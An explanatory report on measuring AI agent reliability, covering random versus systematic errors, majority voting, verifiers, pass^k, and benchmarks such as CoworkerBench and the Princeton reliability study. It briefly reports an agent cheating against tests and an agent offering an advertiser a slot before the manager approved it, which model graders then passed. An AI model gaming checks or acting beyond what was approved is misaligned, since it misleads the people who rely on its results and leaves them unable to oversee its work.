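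Voting removes only random errors. If every copy of the agent assumes that the month comes first in a date written day first, they will all vote for the same wrong date. The table compares the success rate of a 20-step chain when all errors are random and when half are systematic. Every row assumes a 95% success rate per attempt.

| Method at each step | All errors random | Half systematic |
|---|---|---|
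| One attempt, no check | 36% | 36% |
| Majority of three | 86% | 58% |
| Majority of five | 98% | 60% |
| 90% verifier, unlimited retries | 90% | 57% |
| Perfect verifier, unlimited retries | 100% | 60% |
| 90% verifier, one retry, then a person | 90% | 86% |

Once half of the errors are systematic, better checking and more votes make almost no difference. Only the person reduces errors much, by bringing in a worker who doesn't share the agent's mistakes.

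Voting also reduces accuracy when an agent is wrong more often than right and keeps giving the same wrong answer. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time, a majority vote of three succeeds 35% of the time, and adding more votes lowers the rate towards zero. But if the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can still get the most votes, even with less than half of the total.

Voting requires comparable answers too. Votes on a date or a sum of money are easy to count, but two good letters to a customer will rarely match word for word. The voters should also work separately. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) leaves debates between agents out of its main mathematical model because a message in a debate can be persuasive and wrong.

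### How much of the error is random

Whether retries are worthwhile therefore depends on how many of an agent's errors are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running models at least 30 times on most questions and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance here means within-task variance. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

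For work that either passes or fails, this ratio has a practical meaning. If the agent passes a task with probability *p*, the variance is again *p*(1 − *p*), the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the total error is their sum, 1 − *p*. Over a set of tasks,

incoherence = average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ average of (1 − *p*).

Incoherence is the chance that a new attempt succeeds, given that the previous attempt at the same task failed. An incoherence of 0.5 would mean that one retry fixes half of the failures.

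The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), answered questions about their own safety, and fixed real bugs from open-source software (SWE-bench).

In all these settings, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others but more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, improved its accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning that a model wasn't told to do may therefore be a sign that the run has gone wrong.

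Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, meaning that the larger models had learned the right target but were less reliable at following the path to it.

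When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change, as the theory predicts. They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent usually can't undo its actions. Retrying with the same prompt may also help less than the multiple-choice results suggest, because the researchers changed the examples in the prompt between runs as well as the random seed.

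Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence" and what the results imply about future AI. The paper concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. Under that definition, a model whose errors are tiny but mostly random counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never fails. RobertM also objects that the experiments do not support conclusions about future alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models would fit the results equally well. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but holds that a single number does not distinguish failures with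 different causes and remedies. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that simple definitions and measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

The narrow definition is the useful one for a pipeline because it measures what a retry can fix. A firm also needs to know the failure rate. The third objection still applies in practice, because an agent that loses track of a long task needs a shorter task, while one that picks at random between two readings of an instruction needs a clearer instruction.

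### Coding agents that repeat their mistakes

A much smaller study found mostly systematic errors. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-70B five times on each of ten SWE-bench tasks from one code library. Claude failed 21 of its 50 runs. Fifteen of those failures, or 71%, came from three tasks that it misunderstood in the same way all five times.

Each run followed a different sequence of actions, but the same misunderstanding recurred. One bug report described the library silently converting a user's data to another type, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would be removed in future. GPT-5 also misread the task every time. Llama, the weakest of the three, solved it once in five runs.

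A new attempt would have fixed only about 12% of Claude's failures, based on Mehta's results for each task. With five attempts and a perfect verifier, Claude would have solved 70% of tasks instead of 58%, and GPT-5 would have solved 50% instead of 32%. GPT-5, the less consistent model, would have gained more but still finished behind. These figures rest on ten tasks, and Mehta classified the failures himself without hiding which model had produced them, so the 71% is not a general rate for coding agents.

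Mehta's expanded version of the study tests more recent models alongside Claude and GPT-5 on 50 tasks from five libraries. Taking the best of three runs raised Claude's score from 65% to 74% and GPT-5's from 44% to 58%. Extra instructions meant to prevent misreadings made no significant difference. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models repeated the same wrong fix, which suggests that the wording of some tasks is misleading.

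Other coding results show a larger gain from repetition. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that one combination of model and agent software solved 71% of 45 SWE-bench tasks at least once in four runs, against an average of 52% per run. The 19-point difference is the most that a perfect verifier could add. Some models, however, barely vary between runs. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same program in all five runs on 122 of 164 short coding tasks, so repeating those tasks could not have fixed any errors. But the researchers could not verify the model's settings, and OpenAI's models wrote the same program every time on at most 16 tasks.

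Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning when there is no verifier. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time when their runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time when they followed four or more. A firm could send a person the questions on which runs diverge. But more than one in eight of the consistent answers were wrong, and comparing runs would not catch those errors.

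### Errors that different programs share

A natural remedy for systematic errors is to use different workers for the same step. Engineers do this with backup equipment but worry about common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several parts at once. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected a system and both of its backups.

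In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether software has the same weakness. Some engineers had proposed writing several versions of a critical program separately and choosing the output by majority vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

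Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Every shared fault affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the instructions, which an earlier project had already tested. They also stressed that voting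 might still help, though less than the theory predicted.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

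Changing the programming language hardly reduced shared failures. According to Shape of Code, two or more programs failed together on 426 inputs in Pascal and on 424 each in Python and Rust. Only 429 inputs caused shared failures in total, so at least 416 did so in all three languages. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A firm that wants independent attempts should therefore clarify its instructions before it pays for a wider range of models.

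Voting still cut the average number of failures by two thirds. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs, less than a thousandth of the single-program average.

Models share errors on ordinary questions too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more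 errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A firm that replaces every model in its pipeline with the best available may therefore lose some of the independence that made its checks work.

A model is a weaker verifier when it shares the worker's errors, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues had leading models grade the others and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Suppose a verifier solves each step itself and accepts the worker's output if the two answers match. If the verifier is also wrong on half of the worker's failures, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of bad outputs. The share it catches, *d*, is then 0.7. With *d* at 0.7 instead of 0.9, chain success over 20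 steps falls from 90% to 73%, even if retries remove every error that the verifier catches.

A verifier is more valuable if it uses different information from the agent it checks. An agent that reads "03/04" a second time will probably interpret it the same way. A program that compares the date with the one on the plumber's invoice can catch the error however the model interprets dates. Ordinary software can also recompute a payment exactly, or confirm that a policy number exists, without being subject to the model's systematic errors.

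### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for repetition so far comes from a puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a system called MAKER solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and MAKER made every one correctly. Without error correction, an agent with an error rate of one in a thousand would on average make its first mistake after about a thousand moves.

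MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which sees only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Several agents propose a move and the resulting position, and the system accepts a proposal once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

Requiring a lead of *k* votes raises the odds that a single attempt is correct to the power *k*. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, a lead of three turns odds of 19 to 1 into 6,859 to 1, and a 20-step chain succeeds 99.7% of the time. At the same rate, a million-step chain needs a lead of only six for a 98% chance of finishing without an error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of attempts grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

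This holds only if the system votes on every move. If each agent made ten moves before a vote, an error in any of them would spoil the whole proposal, and two proposals would match less often. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves between votes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) connects such work on agents to John von Neumann's much older theorem on computing with unreliable components. The critical success rate in MAKER is 50%. Adding votes can make a step as reliable as one likes above that rate, but makes it less reliable below it.

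The system used a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The researchers chose this model by measuring several models' error rates on a sample of moves and estimating the cost of the whole task with each. More capable models were not cheaper overall, because their lower error rates saved too few votes to offset their higher prices.

MAKER also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, a step called red-flagging. The error rate was about 0.1% for short responses but around 10% for those above roughly 700 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It helped by reducing the number of moves on which two agents were wrong together. Even with red-flagging, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

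Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The moves are tiny and about equally hard, and the researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. A short description of the position contains everything the next agent needs. Each move has one right answer in a fixed format, so votes are easy to count. A rejected proposal has no consequences. The errors were also almost all random. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

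In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested a case where one of these features is missing. They applied similar voting to Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but in the longer puzzles it got a few wrong more than half the time, and it kept making the same mistake. If the right move has a 40% chance on each attempt, it wins a vote that requires a lead of three 23% of the time, and one that requires a lead of ten less than 2% of the time. Voting on single moves failed with more than 11 pieces on each side.

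The remedy gives the agent more context when votes disagree. The agent then predicts eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on what these predictions imply for the current move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the agent a chance to notice it. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs. The method only starts when votes disagree, so it can't help if all the votes agree on a wrong move.

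The hard moves also differed from one model to another, so a second model could take over where the first gets stuck, as a person does in the claims example. This result is more encouraging than those on shared errors, and it suggests that a firm should measure which steps each model fails at instead of assuming that a second model will help.

Most business pipelines resemble Checkers Jumping more than the Towers of Hanoi. A few steps in the claims pipeline, such as copying a policy number or subtracting a deductible, suit MAKER's approach, although ordinary software could do most of them without voting. Deciding whether a policy excludes a certain kind of damage has no fixed format, and a developer can't write down a strategy for it in advance. Every voter may also misread an ambiguous clause in the same way.

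### Work in which only the best attempt counts

Variance helps in best-shot tasks, where failures do almost no harm and one success is enough. For example, two AI systems might try to prove the same ten theorems over several rounds. One proves the same two every time, while the other has a 20% chance of proving each theorem on every attempt. Both prove two theorems per round on average. After 20 rounds, the consistent system has still proved only two, but the erratic one has almost certainly proved at least nine.

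The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a system that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 attempts. But the rarer success is, the better the verifier has to be. In the retry formula with *p* at 1%, a verifier that catches 90% of bad outputs leaves a 9% chance that the result it accepts is good. Catching 99% raises this to 50%, and catching 99.9% raises it to 91%. A check that is good enough for routine steps may therefore be too weak for a hard problem.

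Mathematics with computer-checked proofs, in which AI made rapid progress in 2026, comes closest to perfect checking. A proof is a series system, because one false step invalidates it. An AI system can write its proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker checks that every step follows from the ones before. The checker accepts essentially no false proofs, so thousands of failed attempts waste only computing time. A firm choosing a model for this work should therefore judge it by how often it finds something new and give little weight to how often it fails.

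Few business tasks have such a checker. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 completed 91% of a set of business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 31% on all 20. A firm could reach 91% if it had a perfect verifier and could start again after each failure. But these tasks change company records, so outside a test environment a failed attempt may leave behind a wrong entry or payment. To treat them as best-shot tasks, the firm would need to run the attempts on a copy of its records and apply only the one that passes.

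Repeated attempts also give bad output more chances to pass a flawed verifier. If a test wrongly accepts one kind of bad output, an erratic agent with enough attempts will eventually produce it, and an agent that cheats, as METR found GPT-5.6 Sol did, may produce it much sooner. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof matches the formal statement it receives. If someone has translated the theorem into that statement wrongly, every accepted proof proves the wrong theorem, and a person who understands the original has to find the mistake.

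## Measuring consistency and rare failures instead of averages

An insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims has to pay for the agent's failures, whereas a mathematician with a proof checker can ignore failed attempts. The insurer needs to know how often the agent fails, whether it fails on the same claims every time and how much each failure costs. Most benchmarks report only the average success rate over one run of each task, which gives only the overall failure rate. Measuring the rest requires repeated runs, a record of losses and many more test cases than most benchmarks contain.

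### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs with three measures. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then for that task:

- pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is *p*.
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.
- pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, is *p*^*k*.

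A benchmark's score on each measure is the average over its tasks.

Testers don't know *p*, so they run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. Raising *c*/*n* to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average, because it treats a run paired with itself as two separate successes. An unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over many repetitions of the test, counts only groups of *k* different runs:

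pass^k ≈ [*c*(*c* − 1)…(*c* − *k* + 1)] ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1)].

For pass@k, the estimate is one minus the same fraction with the number of failures, *n* − *c*, in place of *c*.

Suppose an agent settles a claim correctly in four of six runs. The six runs form 15 pairs. Both runs succeed in six pairs, so pass^2 is 40%, whereas squaring the success rate of 4/6 would give 44%. At least one run succeeds in 14 pairs, so pass@2 is 93%. The table adds an easier and a harder claim.

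| Claim | Successes in six runs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 4 | 67% | 93% | 40% |
| Hard | 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| Average | | 67% | 84% | 49% |

Milletarì and Kundu point out that testers have to estimate pass^k for each task before averaging the results. Squaring the average success rate of 67% gives 44% instead of the correct 49%.

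The true pass^k is never below pass@1 raised to the power *k*, again by Jensen's inequality, because the curve *p*^*k* bends upward. For two or more attempts, the two are equal only if every task is equally hard for the agent. When *k* is 2, the gap is exactly the variance in success probability between tasks. The two earlier agents each settle 70% of claims, but the one with the same chance on every claim has a pass^10 of 3%, while the one that always fails on the same kinds of claims has a pass^10 of 70%.

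However, repeating one task ten times differs from completing a chain of ten different steps. If the three claims in the table were independent steps of one chain, with true success rates of 100%, 67% and 33%, the chain would succeed 22% of the time. The average step rate cubed is 30%, and pass^3 is 44%. For any step success rates, these three figures either rise in this order or are equal, because of the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means and Jensen's inequality. An agent that always succeeds at seven of ten steps and always fails the other three has a pass^10 of 70% on those steps, but it never completes a chain that contains all ten. A high pass^k therefore predicts high chain success only if the steps within each job are about equally hard.

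### Office work in a simulated company

*CoworkerBench* uses these measures to test agents on everyday office work. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent works a simulated day in a job such as customer service or auditing. Other AI agents play its colleagues, with their own roles, authority and goals. A language model then judges the run against a list of things the agent had to do or avoid. The run passes only if it meets every item, so each workday is itself a series system.

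The researchers tested 11 models, most of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 20 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task three times. The table gives the results for the best one, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort. The single-run figure covers all 100 tasks, and the other figures cover the 94 tasks with three graded runs.

| Measure | Result | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
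|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on one run | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Succeeds at least once in three runs | 84.0% | 97% |
| Succeeds in all three runs | 50.0% | 32% |

GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded on 50% of the tasks, never succeeded on 16% and had mixed results on 34%. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would be expected to always succeed on only 32% and have mixed results on 65%. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, so the 50% figure is weaker evidence of erratic behaviour than it sounds.

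*CoworkerBench* emphasises pass^3 because a deployed agent has one workday to get right, not the best of three. That is a good argument against pass@3, but it supports pass@1, which measures success on a single attempt. Pass^3 is more useful to a firm that will give an agent the same task repeatedly and wants to stop checking the results.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. With both models at their highest effort, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 57% to 50% on a single run and by 81% to 61% on at least one success in three. GPT-6 Astra led by 40% to 36% on succeeding every time, although a difference this small could be due to chance. A firm with a good verifier would therefore have a clear reason to choose Fable, while one that repeats the same tasks without checking the results would have much less reason to prefer either model.

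An average over different kinds of requirement can also mislead. Agents met 92.8% of the technical requirements, such as correct figures, but only 61.3% of the organisational ones that called for discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. In one task, the agent acts as a television programming director who has to move a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra passed one of three runs. In the other two, it rebuilt the schedule but offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

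With more reasoning, models failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often. General capability was also a poor guide to which models kept confidences. Across 15 models, a broad capability index had a correlation of 0.30 with keeping confidences and 0.87 with everything else. The weaker correlation is based on just 36 checks, and human reviewers agreed with the judge less often on these than on the others. Still, an insurer should test separately whether an agent extracts dates accurately and whether it refrains from promising a payment before anyone has approved it.

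### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by researchers at Princeton University, takes its definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes, sequences of actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The changes include tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions.
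- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every claim is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence equals its success rate. But an insurer can't use that confidence to pick out the bad results. That requires discrimination, meaning the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The study's main predictability score covers both parts. It is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 100% on the claims it handles correctly and 0% on the rest scores 1.

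The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, and made tools fail at random. Overall reliability, the average of every dimension except safety, rose only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models coped well with failed tools, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

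Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Princeton's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The scoring may also contribute, since a weak model can get a high consistency score by failing every time. With only five runs, the score is too high on average. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task should score zero, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2.

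### Whether capability brings reliability

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, a firm can fix the cause or route those tasks elsewhere, but it can do neither if the failures fall on different tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts that reliability would not need separate attention if models became capable enough never to fail, since such an agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argues that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

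Three of the researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, consider the objection further in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft. They estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate problem. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. A straight-line projection of their data would reach perfect reliability within three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

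They also explain that they designed their metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise the reliability scores. Slow growth in those scores therefore doesn't mean that the success rate of whole chains grew slowly. In an unchecked chain, a higher success rate at every independent step raises the chain's success rate even if the remaining errors are as erratic as before. The study's argument is stronger for firms that need to know which results to check.

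*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, shows faster progress on a measure that gives no credit for consistent failure. It tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The researchers used six tries at each question to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

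The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the measure that requires 16 correct answers. Small differences between models on a single try became large on this measure. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points on 16. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on 16. If all questions had been equally hard for it, it would have given 16 correct answers only 70% of the time. It did better because it kept failing on the same few questions, so retries would have fixed very little. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and about half from questions with mixed results.

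Larger models generally did better here, with exceptions such as Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon, which beat Google's flagship. This is compatible with Princeton's finding about smaller models, because a model that always fails has perfect consistency but scores zero on pass^k. New versions also improved quickly. The 16-answer score rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. On this evidence, more capable models succeed more reliably, although even the best single-try score is far below 99.9%.

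Extra reasoning helps more with some kinds of work than others. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. In the claims pipeline, it could make sense for an insurer to use more reasoning to compute a payment, but the insurer would need another kind of check on an agent's reading of photographs.

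### Why an agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines three possible causes of inconsistency in agents that operate a desktop computer: randomness, ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plans. One agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

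A model normally picks each word with some randomness, which developers can switch off. In tests on three small models, switching it off raised pass^3 for two and lowered it from 22% to 17% for the third. Even with it off, each model succeeded on all three runs of a task less often than on a single run, so something other than random word choice was changing the results.

Experiments with larger models pointed to instructions and plans. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in all three runs.

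| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Clearer instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined from earlier runs | 65% | 66% | 42% |
| Original instructions, with feedback and up to five retries | 63% | 71% | 63% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, a single attempt with clearer instructions was about as reliable as up to five retries in which the agent learned only that it had failed. A firm can therefore cheaply try rewriting its instructions before paying for retries or a better model. It would probably see smaller gains than the researchers did, because they used the grading program to decide what the clearer instructions and the feedback should include, while a firm's staff would have to work out for themselves what was unclear. Reusing a plan helped GPT-5 but not Claude, perhaps because the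 tool that summarised earlier runs missed some changes Claude made by writing code.

### The size of failures

A success rate doesn't measure how much each failure costs. Suppose one agent loses $10 in one run in 10, and another loses $10,000 in one run in 10,000. Both lose $1 per run on average, but the second has a much higher success rate, 99.99% compared with 90%. A 20-step chain would succeed 99.8% of the time with the second agent at every step, and 12% of the time with the first.

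The expected loss in the worst share of runs shows the difference in severity. A firm calculates it by averaging the losses in, for example, the worst 0.1% of its runs. Banks use the same measure and call it expected shortfall. If an agent loses *L* with probability *q* and otherwise loses nothing, the expected loss in the worst share *a* is *L* when *q* is at least *a*, and *qL*/*a* when *q* is smaller.

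| Runs included | Loses $10 in one run in 10 | Loses $10,000 in one run in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | $1 | $1 |
| Worst 10% | $10 | $10 |
| Worst 0.1% | $10 | $1,000 |
| Worst 0.01% | $10 | $10,000 |

The two agents still look identical if the firm compares their worst 10% of results, so it has to choose a share small enough to separate rare disasters from routine mistakes. It can use its volume of work as a guide. For an insurer that handles 1,000 claims a day, the worst 0.1% is about one claim a day.

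The safety score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accounts for severity only as an average. It is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one with high-severity violations in 1% of runs. The researchers keep this score out of the overall average because a high average could conceal a rare catastrophe, and they treat any decline in the safety score as a separate constraint. A firm should also record violations at each level of severity, preferably with an estimate of their cost. In the study's customer-service tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which are easy to express in dollars.

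### How many test runs a firm needs

A test may miss rare losses entirely. An agent that loses $10,000 in one run out of 10,000 has a 74% chance of losing nothing in a 3,000-run test, and every measure of severity would then be zero.

A clean test does put a limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability *q*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives

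*q* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A firm that sees no failures in *n* runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a success rate of at least 99% takes about 300 runs without a failure, 99.9% about 3,000 and 99.99% about 30,000. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 runs. A perfect record on a handful of runs shows little, since an agent with a 55% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

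A good agent can also fail such a test. One that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent would need to fail only about once in 28,000 runs to have a 90% chance. A firm that insists on no failures in the test is in practice demanding an agent much better than its stated target.

Testing a whole pipeline can require far fewer runs than testing each step separately. Showing that one step reaches the 99.5% success rate needed for a 90% target over 20 steps takes about 600 clean runs, or 12,000 for all 20 steps. But 29 clean runs of the full pipeline, or 580 steps in total, are enough to show that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. Testing the full pipeline also captures any dependence between steps, though the firm should save the intermediate outputs so that it can trace failures.

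These numbers assume that every run uses a new task, drawn at random from the work the agent will do. Repeating the same tasks gives less information. Milletarì and Kundu show that if a firm tests *M* tasks *N* times each, the variance of its estimated success rate is

(between-task variance + within-task variance ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*.

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the within-task part of the variance. In one simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5. In the worst case, where an agent always succeeds on some kinds of claim and always fails on others, 3,000 runs without a failure on 100 different claims provide no more evidence than 100 runs, one per claim. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3% instead of 0.1%.

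For a fixed number of runs, a firm therefore estimates the average success rate most precisely by running each task once. But it has to repeat at least some tasks to learn how consistent the agent is and whether retries would help. It might sensibly run a few thousand different claims, most of them once and a few hundred several times.

The computing cost is often manageable. A run of GPT-6.2 Astra on *CoworkerBench* cost $2.28, so 3,000 runs would cost about $6,800. Grading can cost more. If a person needs ten minutes to check each result, checking 3,000 results takes 500 hours.

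### Errors in grading

Automatic graders save most of that time but make mistakes, which matter more as agents improve. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of good results at random, a perfect agent scores 99% on single runs but 85% on a measure that requires all 16 runs to succeed. Kelly and colleagues had a second model review the failures in their benchmark, and it judged that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might be correct. If that share applies to GPT-6.2 Astra and the grading mistakes were random, they lowered its 16-answer score by about one point.

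A grader that accepts bad results is more dangerous, because it makes a clean test less informative. If it catches a share *d* of failures at random, the limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(*nd*). This share can be low when a model judges work without a list of specific requirements. In *CoworkerBench*, five models read records of workdays and decided whether the agent had handled each one well. Four of them rejected only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. If *d* is 30%, the limit after a clean test of 3,000 runs is about 0.33%, more than three times the limit with a perfect grader.

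That calculation also assumes that the grader's misses are random. On the two days when GPT-6.2 Astra made its unapproved offer, the five models approved its work in all 30 readings, and many of their explanations called the offer proper. Extra runs would not reveal a failure that the grader marks as correct. The benchmark's main judge did much better because it had specific requirements to check. Human reviewers agreed with its verdict on 142 of 150 runs, but in all eight disagreements the judge passed a run that the reviewers failed, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high.

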